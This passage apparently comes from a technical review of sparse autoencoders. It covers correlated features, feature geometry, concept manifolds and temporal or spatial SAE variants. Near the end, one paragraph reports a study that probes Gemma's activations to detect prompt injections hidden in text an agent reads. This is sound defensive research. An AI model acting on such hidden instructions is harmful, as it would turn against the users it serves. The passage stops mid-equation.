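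Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how accurately each latent's firing matched the presence of its closest feature, using F1, a score that combines missed and false firings and has a maximum of 1. The best type of SAE, the Matryoshka SAE, reached only about 0.88. Linear probes that they trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

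Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then changed one property of the data at a time, with L0 fixed at 25. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction for every type of SAE except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered. F1 fell slightly. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the effect was small, and they suggest that hierarchy and superposition mattered more.

The derivation of δ supports this explanation. With the default settings, the correlation between the copula's underlying variables typically has a magnitude of about 0.05. If two features each fire on 0.39% of inputs, a correlation of 0.05 makes them fire together about 1.5 times as often as they would by chance, but δ is only 0.002. A specific feature that fires only when its parent does, and on a fifth of those inputs, has a δ of 0.2, which is a hundred times as large.

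The experiment also covers only weak correlations. The generator scales back any setting that would produce an invalid correlation matrix, and its formulas give typical correlations of only about 0.08 even at the strongest setting. In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the rank of the correlation matrix (the number of shared factors behind the correlations) from 1 to 100 and found a negligible effect. They say that rank doesn't change the strength of the correlations, but under their formula the typical size grows with the square root of the rank, from about 0.006 to 0.06 here. Both results show that weak, scattered correlations do little harm, but neither experiment tested strong ones. The experiments also don't measure the effect of hierarchy, because they varied the depth of the trees but didn't remove them.

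### Correlated concepts in text

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) tested SAEs on strongly correlated concepts, using activations from real language models. The researchers used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They made pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated in the SAEs' training text. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, stayed the same, so any change came from the SAEs' training data.

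Each concept was scored by how closely the best single latent tracked it. Most methods held up until the correlation reached about 0.5 and then got worse. Probes trained with labels followed the same pattern, so the decline isn't specific to SAEs. It is gradual because sentences with only one of two correlated values become rarer as the correlation rises. If each value is present in half of the sentences, a quarter of sentences have only one of them at a correlation of 0.5, and 5% do at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, no method can separate the values without further assumptions.

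Even at low correlations, most latents reflected a single concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers kept improving as they were allowed to use more latents, up to at least ten.

Mueller and colleagues also steered the models by setting the most influential latent for each concept value to five times its maximum. They divided the effect on the intended value by the total effect on the values of other concepts. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, this ratio averaged 0.25 whether the correlation in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so the side effects together were about four times as large as the intended effect. For TopK SAEs, it rose from 0.25 at the lower correlation to 0.32 at the higher one.

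The side effects therefore can't come mainly from correlated training data. They may come from how later layers process the change, or from its size, which far exceeds anything in normal activations. The average may also hide damage to the correlated values, because it includes all the others.

Steering two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Predicting the joint effect from the separate ones gave an R² of at least 0.93 for every type of SAE, even at a correlation of 0.9. Two latents can therefore act without interfering with each other even though each affects several concepts, so additive effects are not evidence that each latent controls a separate concept.

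### When is correlation harmless?

The outcome depends on the SAE's capacity and on whether each feature also occurs without the other.

| SAE | Each feature often occurs without the other | One feature never occurs without the other |
|---|---|---|
| Enough latents and the right L0 | Learns both features | Absorption |
| No latent for one of them | Hedging, which a strong penalty may reduce if the correlation is positive | Hedging, regardless of the penalty |
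| Enough latents but L0 too low | Latents mix in correlated features | Absorption pays off more, because each merger frees a place |

Even in the harmless case, the latents fire together more or less often than chance predicts, because the features do. These small examples therefore suggest that recovery theorems requiring low co-occurrence are stricter than necessary. But when features are strongly correlated, few inputs distinguish them, so even an SAE with enough capacity may need much more data.

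Real SAEs probably lack latents for many features, since even very wide ones appear to miss some. With many latents, δ becomes the latent's coefficient in a regression that predicts the missing feature from all the latents. The missing feature therefore contaminates a latent only if that latent helps predict it when the other latents' values are known.

In the earlier two-topic example, "plaintiff" and "statute" each occur independently on 10% of legal tokens and never in the other half of the text. If an SAE has a latent for "plaintiff" but none for "statute", the "plaintiff" latent takes on about 0.05 of "statute", because "statute" is present on 10% of tokens with "plaintiff" and 4.7% of all others. If the SAE also has a latent that fires on every legal token, that latent takes on 0.10 of "statute" and the "plaintiff" latent takes on none. A latent for shared context can thus prevent hedging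 in specific latents, but it then carries a little of every missing feature that is common in that context.

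## Does the dependence come from the model or from the autoencoder?

In most of the examples so far, latents depend on one another because the features behind them occur together in the data. The model can also create dependence if it stores features along directions that overlap or cancel, so that the presence of one changes whether an SAE can detect the other. Or the SAE may split one concept among several latents, which then depend on one another even if the concept is unrelated to everything else.

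The way a network stores features can make latents dependent even when the features are independent. Suppose two features occur independently, each with strength 1 on 1% of inputs, and the network stores them in opposite directions, v and −v. They cancel on the 0.01% of inputs that have both. An SAE with a perfect latent for each direction would then activate each latent on 0.99% of inputs, but never both together. If the latents were independent, they would fire together on about 98 inputs per million. The SAE has made no error, so all of this dependence comes from the network.

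### How networks store correlated features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied small autoencoders that compress a list of features f into fewer numbers, Wf, and then rebuild the list. If wᵢ is the direction the network gives to feature i, the output for that feature is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum is the interference from the other features. Elhage and colleagues found that anti-correlated features, which seldom occur together, tend to get opposite directions. The interference between them is then negative, and the ReLU turns negative outputs into zero. Such features cancel only when both occur. Correlated features would often cancel if they had opposite directions, so they tend to get orthogonal directions, or to lie side by side if there isn't enough room. An SAE trained on such a network would find anti-correlated features together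 even less often than they occur together in the data.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can also be useful. Suppose two features always occur together with strength 1, and both get the same direction, with a squared length of 1/2. Each output then gets 1/2 from its own feature and 1/2 from interference, which add up to the correct value of 1. This takes one dimension and a total squared weight of 1, whereas two orthogonal unit directions take two dimensions and a total squared weight of 2. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours arrangements that exploit correlations.

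To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on text from Wikipedia. Each input records which of 10,000 frequent words occur in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months form a circle. This matches the text, where January appears more often with February and December than with August. "December" raises the output for "Christmas", but all twelve months together have almost no effect on it because their contributions nearly cancel. The reconstruction of a rare word can depend on the other words in the passage. The autoencoder almost entirely fails to reconstruct "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improve its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contain it.

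The same correlations can lead to different geometries, depending on how many dimensions the network has. When 12 artificial features had correlations that formed a ring, autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature its own orthogonal direction. In the Wikipedia experiment, words with related meanings clustered at 200 dimensions and less so at 800, but the clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

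Directions that lie close together can add positive dependence between latents. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and one feature occurs with strength 3, the activation has a component of 1.5 along the other direction. This may activate the other feature's latent, unless the encoder has learned to correct for it. Since correlation brought the directions together, the network would then exaggerate a dependence already in the data. It is uncertain whether large language models do this to the same extent, because the autoencoders here have a much simpler task and use the same weights to compress and rebuild their inputs.

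Prieto and colleagues also show that a circle isn't always a sign of correlated features. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The network's representations of the cities still formed a map, because the task required it to learn each city's coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in the representations that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

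### Correlated inputs make the geometry repeatable

If a network arranges its features by chance, one trained from a different random start should arrange them differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested how this depends on correlations. Their small classifiers take evidence for several classes as input, compress it into fewer dimensions and output the class with the most evidence. For each setting, they trained ten networks from different random starts and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of class directions in each network. They then correlated these similarities between networks. A score of 1 means two networks have the same arrangement up to rotation.

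| Evidence for different classes | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Correlated globally | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the global condition, the classes form a ring, and each input makes the classes near a random point on the ring more likely to be active. This relates every class to every other, which leaves little freedom in how to arrange them, whereas correlating classes in pairs fixes only the relation between the two classes in each pair.

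Stevinson and colleagues suggest that features move apart to reduce interference when they often occur together. The scores can't confirm this because they measure how similar the networks' arrangements are, not what those arrangements look like. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, though, correlated words moved closer together. The task may explain the difference, because a classifier has to tell apart classes that are present together, while an autoencoder can use one word as evidence for another.

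Image classifiers show a similar consistency. Vision transformers trained from different random starts scored between 0.80 and 0.99, even though each image has only one label, so the labels can't occur together. Stevinson and colleagues think the arrangement reflects which classes are hard for the network to distinguish. When they started from a model pretrained on millions of images, accuracy on a ten-class task was close to 100%, and the order of the classes became random again.

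A stable geometry is therefore evidence that the data and the task shaped it, but it doesn't show that the network merely copied the correlations in its input. An unstable geometry can still make latents dependent, as in the example of the opposite directions, but the affected pairs would differ between trained networks.

### One concept, many latents

The SAE adds dependence of its own when a concept takes the form of a curve or surface. Bhalla and colleagues studied such concept manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for days, years, colours and temperatures. They found these shapes from the main directions of variation in the activations, without using an SAE. When they moved an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. So the curves exist in the network and affect its output, however an SAE divides them up.

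As explained in the first section, an SAE can span a curve with a small group of latents that fire together, and their strengths give the position on the curve. It can also tile the curve with latents that each cover one stretch and tend not to fire together.

A circle around the origin falls between these cases. Two latents at right angles could span it if they could take negative values, as the spanning theorem of Bhalla and colleagues allows. SAE latents can't, but three spaced 120 degrees apart are enough. In the sparsest code, two fire at almost every point, so each latent fires on two thirds of the circle and each pair on one third. If the concept appears on 1% of tokens, each pair fires together about 75 times as often over the whole text as it would if the latents were independent. Among tokens that contain the concept, each pair fires together on 33%, compared with the 44% expected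 under independence. Whether the latents fire together more or less often than chance therefore depends on which tokens we count.

A sparsity penalty can favour tiling. On a circle of radius 1, a latent pointing exactly at an activation reconstructs it with an L1 penalty of 1, ignoring shrinkage and the factor λ. For an activation halfway between two of n evenly spaced latents, the penalty is 1/cos(π/n), which is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Adding latents keeps lowering this penalty, but by less each time. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents.

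If one common curve can use so many latents, few may be left for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated how an SAE would divide 100 million latents among features to minimise its loss. When the most common feature was a curve whose loss fell slowly with more latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features. However, when they trained SAEs on points whose distance from the origin also varied, these didn't tile the shape, and extra latents soon stopped helping. They leave open which case is closer to real networks.

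### What the sign of a coupling means

To find latents that belong to the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues use the couplings Jᵢⱼ of the Ising model described earlier. With sⱼ equal to 1 if latent j fires and 0 otherwise, the odds that latent i fires are

P(sᵢ = 1 | all others) / P(sᵢ = 0 | all others) = exp(hᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

When latent j fires, it multiplies these odds by exp(Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.7 roughly doubles them, and −0.7 roughly halves them. Bhalla and colleagues write −1 instead of 0 for a silent latent, which changes the size of the couplings but not their signs. They expect three patterns within a group of latents that represents one curve.

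| How the SAE represents the curve | Latents in the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning | About as many as the dimensions of the flat space that contains the curve | Mostly positive |
| Tiling with little overlap ("shattering") | Many more | Mostly negative |
| Many overlapping, partly redundant latents ("dilution") | Many more | Mixed |

The couplings come from predicting each latent from all the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings. An algorithm then searches for groups of strongly coupled latents. It uses the couplings' absolute values because latents on the same curve can either attract or exclude each other.

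Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data made from 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each input combined four shapes chosen uniformly at random, so the shapes were independent apart from their fixed number. They also lay in random directions. Neither correlated concepts nor a trained network could therefore explain why latents for the same shape were related. That dependence came from how the SAE divided up each shape. In SAEs with 8 to 16 active latents, the couplings between latents formed clear groups that matched the true shapes, but with more active latents, each shape's group broke into pieces.

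This test used TopK SAEs, which activate a fixed number of latents for each input. This constraint creates dependence under any method that conditions on all the other latents. It also violates the Ising interpretation's assumption that every combination of latents can occur. The groups evidently stood out anyway, but individual negative couplings in these SAEs are weak evidence of tiling.

Tiling is also harder to detect in text than in the artificial data. Suppose ten latents tile a concept without overlapping. If the concept appears on 1% of tokens, each latent fires on 0.1%, and we would expect each pair to fire together by chance only once in a million tokens. Observing no joint firings would therefore be weak evidence of tiling, and the penalty would probably remove the coupling. In the artificial data each shape appears in a twelfth of inputs, so for ten such latents we would expect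 about 69 joint firings per pair in a million inputs. For the three latents on a circle, a single coupling between two of them also can't capture how their relation depends on the third. When the third fires, exactly one of the two fires, but when it doesn't, either both fire or neither does.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE for Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. Some latents for years responded to the last digit, and so fired for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Latents for days tended to respond most strongly to particular days. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are mostly in the diluted state, which is the hardest to recognise from couplings.

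They also compared five ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional firing probabilities separated the concepts best, while grouping by the similarity of decoder directions failed. The comparison used only nine latents, so it is weak evidence of how the method works on a full dictionary. In a wider search without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

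The sign of the coupling can distinguish spanning from tiling only if we already know that the latents belong to one curve. Two latents that don't share a curve can have a positive coupling because their features occur together, or a negative one because their features exclude each other or because of absorption. The sign is ambiguous even for the days of the week. A token for "Monday" is not also a token for "Tuesday", so the latents for the days would tend to exclude one another whether the SAE had tiled a circle or found seven separate features.

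### When the sparsity budget forces a switch

An SAE must sometimes divide a smooth shape, because an accurate SAE with k active latents must switch active sets between nearby points if the activations vary locally in more than k directions (Lubana and colleagues, Proposition 4.2). The proposition also covers exactly k directions, but that case needs an extra condition, such as curvature, because a single latent can reconstruct a straight segment along its own direction without switching.

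How near the points are depends on the error. Suppose the activations evenly fill a ball of radius r in m dimensions. With one active set of k latents, where k is less than m, the average squared error is at least

r²(m − k)/(m + 2)

For a flat disc of radius r and a single latent, this average squared error is r²/4. An SAE with an average squared error of ε² can therefore keep the same latent active only over discs of radius at most 2ε, so a more accurate SAE must switch latents more often.

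The relevant number of directions is the total across everything in the activation. A token with 30 concepts that each vary in two ways has 60 local dimensions, so an SAE with 50 active latents would have to switch somewhere, even though no single concept is complicated. This switching creates negative dependence between latents for neighbouring regions. But the theorem doesn't determine which concept the SAE will divide, and SAEs can also switch when they don't have to. The TopK SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained had 64 to 256 active latents, far more than any one curve needs, and still spread single curves over many latents. In a TopK SAE, covering part of a curve with one latent instead of two frees an active latent to represent another feature.

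### Training the autoencoder again

If two SAEs are trained on the same activations and differ only in their random starting weights, any difference in their learned latents comes from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test with the training data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

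In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Across nine of these Pythia SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many unshared latents had a clear meaning, so they weren't all noise. Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

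The study compares latents, not the dependence between them, but it limits what we can say about dependence. If each latent had a 30% chance of having a counterpart in the second SAE, regardless of the others, both latents in a pair would have counterparts only 9% of the time. For the other 91% of pairs, we couldn't check whether the same two latents depend on each other in the second SAE. Among strongly linked pairs, the share with both counterparts may be higher than 9%, because the most common latents in the Pythia SAEs usually did have counterparts.

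Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs differ between runs because they can tile the same shape in many equally good ways. This is plausible, but circles alone can't explain much of the mismatch. If two SAEs each place n evenly spaced latents around a circle, every latent in one is within 180/n degrees of a latent in the other. With four or more latents each, a latent and its closest match have a cosine similarity of at least 0.71, just enough to count as shared. The mismatch can be larger for shapes with more dimensions, or when the two SAEs use different numbers of latents for the same shape.

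Comparing whole groups of latents may be more informative. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE and found that their individual latents matched poorly, but their codes for points on the same curve had very similar structure. This supports the view that the curve comes from the network, while the SAE determines how it is divided among latents. However, some agreement is inevitable, because any SAE that reconstructs a curve accurately must preserve its shape in the codes.

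Changing an SAE's width can also change the dependence between its latents while the network stays the same. The decline of co-occurrence clusters in wider SAEs may be an example. A narrow SAE might span a curve with latents that fire together, while a wide one might tile it with mutually exclusive latents. The dependence would then change from positive to negative, even though the network represents the same curve. A dependence that changes with seed or width is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises its features, but the change doesn't show that the network has no structure there.

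### Evidence that separates the causes

The three causes can act together. Correlations in the data shape the network's geometry, which affects how the SAE divides the activations. A useful experiment changes one stage and leaves as much of the rest as possible unchanged.

| Change | What stays the same | Likely source if the dependence disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the SAE to text with a different mix of topics | Network and SAE | The text |
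| Train a new SAE with another seed, width or design | Text and network | The SAE |
| Train a new network from another random start, then a new SAE | Text | A chance arrangement in the network, or the SAE |
| Train a new SAE on artificial activations that combine the old latents' directions independently | Directions and SAE design | Features that occur together in the text |

For the third change, researchers should first measure how much the dependence varies between SAEs trained on the same network. Otherwise they might attribute a difference to the network that a new SAE would have produced anyway. The artificial activations in the last row also reproduce any mistakes in the first SAE's dictionary. If that SAE tiled a circle with several latents, each latent would become a separate feature in the new data.

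A dependence that appears across many seeds is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but it could still come from the SAE's design. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so SAEs with different seeds can all learn the same mutual exclusion between a general latent and a specific one. If the dependence also appears across different widths and designs, the SAE is a less likely cause. Even then, latents for "plaintiff" and "statute" may fire together in every SAE only because legal texts contain both words. To show that the network itself links them, researchers would need evidence from the network, such as an intervention on one feature that changes how the network processes the other.

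## Do methods that model dependence find better features?

If the independence assumption in SAE training damages features, a method that drops it should find better ones. Researchers have tried dropping it for neighbouring tokens, neighbouring image patches and latents within one code. But most of their methods change more than the prior. They may also give the encoder information from other tokens or patches, add parameters, or decode from more active latents, and any of these changes could improve the features by itself.

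None of the methods drops independence altogether.

| Method | Dependence it builds in | What it still treats as independent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Earlier tokens predict part of each activation | Whatever the prediction leaves over | A very large attention module |
| Temporal SAE | A fifth of the latents change little between adjacent tokens | The other latents | Two activations in memory per training example |
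| Persistent SAE | Each latent keeps part of its earlier value | New firings, and different latents | Training on unbroken text, and a decoder that reads hundreds of values |
| Spatial-SAE | Some latents agree between neighbouring patches, others differ | Different latents | Usually worse reconstruction |
| Block-sparse featurizer | The latents in a block fire together | Different blocks, and different tokens | Wasted values when an input needs only part of a block |
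| KronSAE | Latents in a group share components | Different groups, and different tokens | Less freedom for the encoder |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Each choice of latent depends on earlier choices | Different tokens | One search of the dictionary per active latent |

### Three ways to link tokens

Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana and colleagues, splits each code into a predicted part p and a novel part n, which share one dictionary D:

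x̂⁽ᵗ⁾ = D(p⁽ᵗ⁾ + n⁽ᵗ⁾)

An attention layer computes p as a weighted average of the encoded earlier tokens, using the current token to choose the weights. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes n from the remainder, x − Dp. Only n has to be sparse, so in the Bayesian reading of the loss, n is assumed to be i.i.d. across tokens, but the full code p + n need not be. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the residuals may not satisfy this assumption. For instance, when a text changes subject, several tokens in a row may be hard to predict, so the latents in n would fire in bursts.

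The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues keeps an ordinary encoder that sees one token at a time and changes the loss. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level features and, as in a Matryoshka SAE, trains them to reconstruct the activation on their own as well as together with the rest. A further term acts only on the high-level part of the code, u. For a batch of N shuffled pairs of adjacent tokens, with s as cosine similarity, the term for pair i is

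−log [ exp s(uᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾, uᵢ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) / Σⱼ exp s(uᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾, uⱼ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) ]

plus a matching term with the two tokens swapped. It falls when a token's high-level code resembles its own predecessor's more than it resembles the predecessors in other pairs. Without the comparison with other pairs, the high-level code could satisfy the loss by staying constant everywhere. SAE codes are non-negative, so s lies between 0 and 1, and even a perfect separation of the pairs lowers the term by less than 1 from log N, its value when all similarities are equal. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a different formula might suit sparse codes better.

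The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues gives each latent j a memory. If aⱼ is the latent's new activation on a token, the decoder reads the running average

hⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ = λⱼhⱼ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾

The model learns a separate λⱼ, between 0 and 0.999, for each latent. At 0, the latent behaves as it would in a standard SAE. Once a latent stops firing, its value halves every token if λⱼ is 0.5, about every 7 tokens if λⱼ is 0.9, and about every 690 tokens if λⱼ is 0.999. Unlike the Temporal SAE, this method doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance which latents should be slow.

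The methods also differ in size. A Persistent SAE with 16,384 latents has 16,384 more parameters than a standard SAE of the same width. According to Luo and colleagues, the attention module of Temporal Feature Analysis has about 1.07 billion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as a standard SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

### Reconstruction hardly improves

Lubana and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and standard SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. Temporal Feature Analysis explained 73% of the variance in stories, 79% in web text and 75% in code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for BatchTopK SAEs. Temporal Feature Analysis includes an attention module and has far more parameters, so these similar results don't show that it is efficient. Luo and colleagues retrained Temporal Feature Analysis on the same number of tokens as their own method, with 20 novel latents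 per token, and found that it reconstructed activations less accurately than a Persistent SAE.

The predicted part of the code supplies 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 64% to 66%. One possible explanation is that all activations share a large constant component, which adds length but no variance, and that this constant makes up much of the predicted part.

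Luo and colleagues compared the other two methods with standard SAEs, using the same width, token budget and target of 20 active latents. Their interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a short explanation of a latent to predict its firing.

| SAE | Variance explained: Pythia, Gemma | Interpretability: Pythia, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.94, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 0.92, 0.72 | 0.87, 0.89 |
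| Temporal | 0.93, 0.70 | 0.87, 0.85 |
| Persistent | 0.93, 0.73 | 0.86, 0.85 |

Neither temporal method is ahead on either measure. We would expect this for reconstruction, because past latents removed less than 1% of a standard SAE's error in Luo and colleagues' earlier test. For interpretability, the Persistent SAE's average combines different results for fast and slow latents. The faster half scored 0.93 and 0.89, while the slowest 1% scored 0.84 and 0.79. An explanation based on single tokens probably suits a latent for a letter sequence better than a latent for a topic that spans a page.

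The Persistent SAE's decoder reads 400 to 500 nonzero values per token, compared with about 20 in the others, which might have given it an unfair advantage. When Luo and colleagues let the decoder read only the 20 largest values, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard SAEs. Past firings determine all the values carried over from earlier tokens, so a sender would need to transmit only the 22 or so new firings per token. But a person who wants to know why the decoder produced a particular reconstruction still has hundreds of values to look at.

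### Smoother codes are partly built in

These methods differ most clearly from standard SAEs in how slowly their codes change. On stories, Lubana and colleagues found that the predicted code had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations and 0.18 to the quickly changing part. The novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs, as noted earlier, scored about 0.36 and 0.54.

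This shows that the method separates slow changes from fast ones. It is weaker evidence that the slow part contains better features, because p is an average over earlier tokens, and averaging removes fast changes from almost any signal. If a latent's activations were independent from token to token, a running average of them with λ = 0.9 would still have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens.

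Luo and colleagues checked how much of their own method's smoothness comes from averaging. They used a measure from Bhalla and colleagues. For each latent that fires in a text, it divides the latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens by the change in the activation, so lower values mean smoother codes. For the slowest 1% of latents, the running averages scored 0.05 in Pythia and 0.03 in Gemma, against 0.14 to 0.15 for standard SAEs. The new activations of the same latents scored 0.21 and 0.26, which is rougher than a standard SAE. The smoothness therefore comes from the averaging, as Luo and colleagues also say.

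The Temporal SAE has no such averaging, so its smoothness must come from what the encoder learned. In Gemma, Bhalla and colleagues found that its high-level latents were smoother than the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE (0.10 against 0.15), but its low-level latents were rougher (0.15 against 0.12). Over the whole dictionary the two methods differed by only 0.01, so the loss seems mainly to have sorted latents into slow and fast ones.

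Even the sorting may be fragile. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and got nearly the same values as Bhalla and colleagues for Gemma. In Pythia, however, their high-level latents were rougher than their low-level ones (0.18 and 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the opposite (0.09 and 0.17). The two groups also did not differ clearly in how long activations stayed aligned with a latent after it fired, though Luo and colleagues' own λ values did predict that duration in both models.

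### Events, ambiguous sentences and topics

A better test is whether the slow codes track something researchers can identify independently. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, then measured how similar the codes were for tokens within the same event and across different events. Predicted codes were much more similar within events than across them. Novel codes and standard SAE codes had low similarity even within an event.

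Tokens in the same event are also closer together, which complicates this result. Any code that averages over recent tokens will be more similar for nearby tokens, wherever the events begin and end. A fairer comparison would use pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within one event and some across a boundary. The blocks in the similarity maps seem to line up with the event boundaries, which distance alone wouldn't produce, but these are visual comparisons.

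The second test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" turns out to be a verb. Lubana and colleagues collected 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", and averaged the codes within each sentence's subject, verb and object. They argued that a code that keeps the correct interpretation available should relate the three phrases the same way in both versions. The predicted code did, while the similarities between the phrases' standard SAE codes changed a great deal from one version to the other.

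I find this hard to interpret as evidence of correct parsing. The two versions contain different words, so any code that is sensitive to individual words will change between them. A code that ignored the ambiguity could pass by being insensitive to both. The clusterings of individual sentences are more direct evidence, because the predicted code grouped words according to the correct parse while a standard SAE followed the misleading one. However, these are selected examples.

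An intervention on the word-grid task gives firmer support. Only the predicted code clearly reproduced the layout of the nine words. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the final token's representation with that of another word on the grid, to see whether the model would predict that word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words with the predicted code and for none with any other code. That success rate is modest, but smoothness alone wouldn't shift the model's predictions toward the correct neighbours.

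Bhalla and colleagues tested the Temporal SAE by training probes on exam questions to identify each token's subject area, source question and part of speech. The Temporal SAE did better than standard SAEs on subject and question, and about as well or slightly worse on part of speech. Identifying the question is close to the Temporal SAE's training objective, which teaches the high-level latents to distinguish a token's neighbors from tokens in other texts. Subject is a more independent test, because two questions in the same subject are different texts.

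In a control on Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues kept the division of the dictionary and the pairs of tokens but replaced the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between adjacent codes. With probes limited to five latents, accuracy fell by 0.07 for subject and 0.10 for question. The comparison with other texts therefore improves accuracy on these tasks beyond what the division and the penalty achieve. In another variant, they paired each token with a random earlier one instead of the token just before it. Accuracy rose by 0.11 for question and fell by 0.10 for part of speech. The prior changes which features the SAE finds, so whether the result is better depends on what the researcher wants from it.

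Luo and colleagues joined segments of exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Probes that used the slowest latents of a Persistent SAE did nearly as well as probes that used latents chosen with the subject labels. Averaging over tokens helps with this task because the subject stays the same throughout a segment. With λ = 0.9 and independent noise on each token, a running average reduces the noise variance to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), or about 5%, of its original value, the same reduction as a simple average of 19 tokens. To test whether averaging explained the whole result, they added running averages to standard SAEs that were already trained. They report that learning latents and timescales together worked better.

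In their last test, Luo and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They had Gemma 2 2B read records of agents at work and trained a probe to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text. They used only failed attacks, so that no malicious action by the agent could reveal the injection. Standard SAE codes and fast latents gave the strongest signal at that point, but their signal faded towards chance over the next few hundred tokens. The slow latents kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. Moving Gemma's activations along the direction found by the slow-latent probe also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether Gemma reported an injection.

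The running average can explain only a small part of this persistence unless λ is very close to 1. The slowest of the Gemma latents that Luo and colleagues list as examples has a λ of 0.918, so its value halves about every 8 tokens and almost nothing is left after 350 tokens. Latents like this one must fire again on later tokens to persist that long. Luo and colleagues think this renewed firing contributes to the persistence and reflects information that Gemma's activations still carry. If so, part of the benefit comes from learning a latent that responds to this information, and a model without a memory could in principle learn the same latent.

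Steering is a different kind of test because it doesn't directly reward smooth codes. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma with 30 features and had a language model judge whether the intended concept appeared and whether the text stayed coherent. High-level latents gave a better trade-off between the two than latents from standard SAEs, which often made the model repeat particular words. Steering usually adds the same direction at every token, which should suit latents that normally stay active for long stretches.

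They also used a Temporal SAE to look for differences between preferred and rejected answers in a dataset on harmful requests. It found latents for crime and violence, but also for formal language and quotations. The latter led them to notice that rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for preferred answers. The SAE led them to this difference without their having to suspect it beforehand, though a word count would also have revealed it.

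### Linking image patches

Spatial-SAE, by Mencattini and colleagues, splits the code of patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and an innovation part rᵢ. The smooth part is for content that extends over neighbouring patches, such as grass, and the innovation part is for local details, such as a thin pole in front of a wall. Besides reconstruction error and sparsity, the loss contains the spatial term

(μ/2) · [Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

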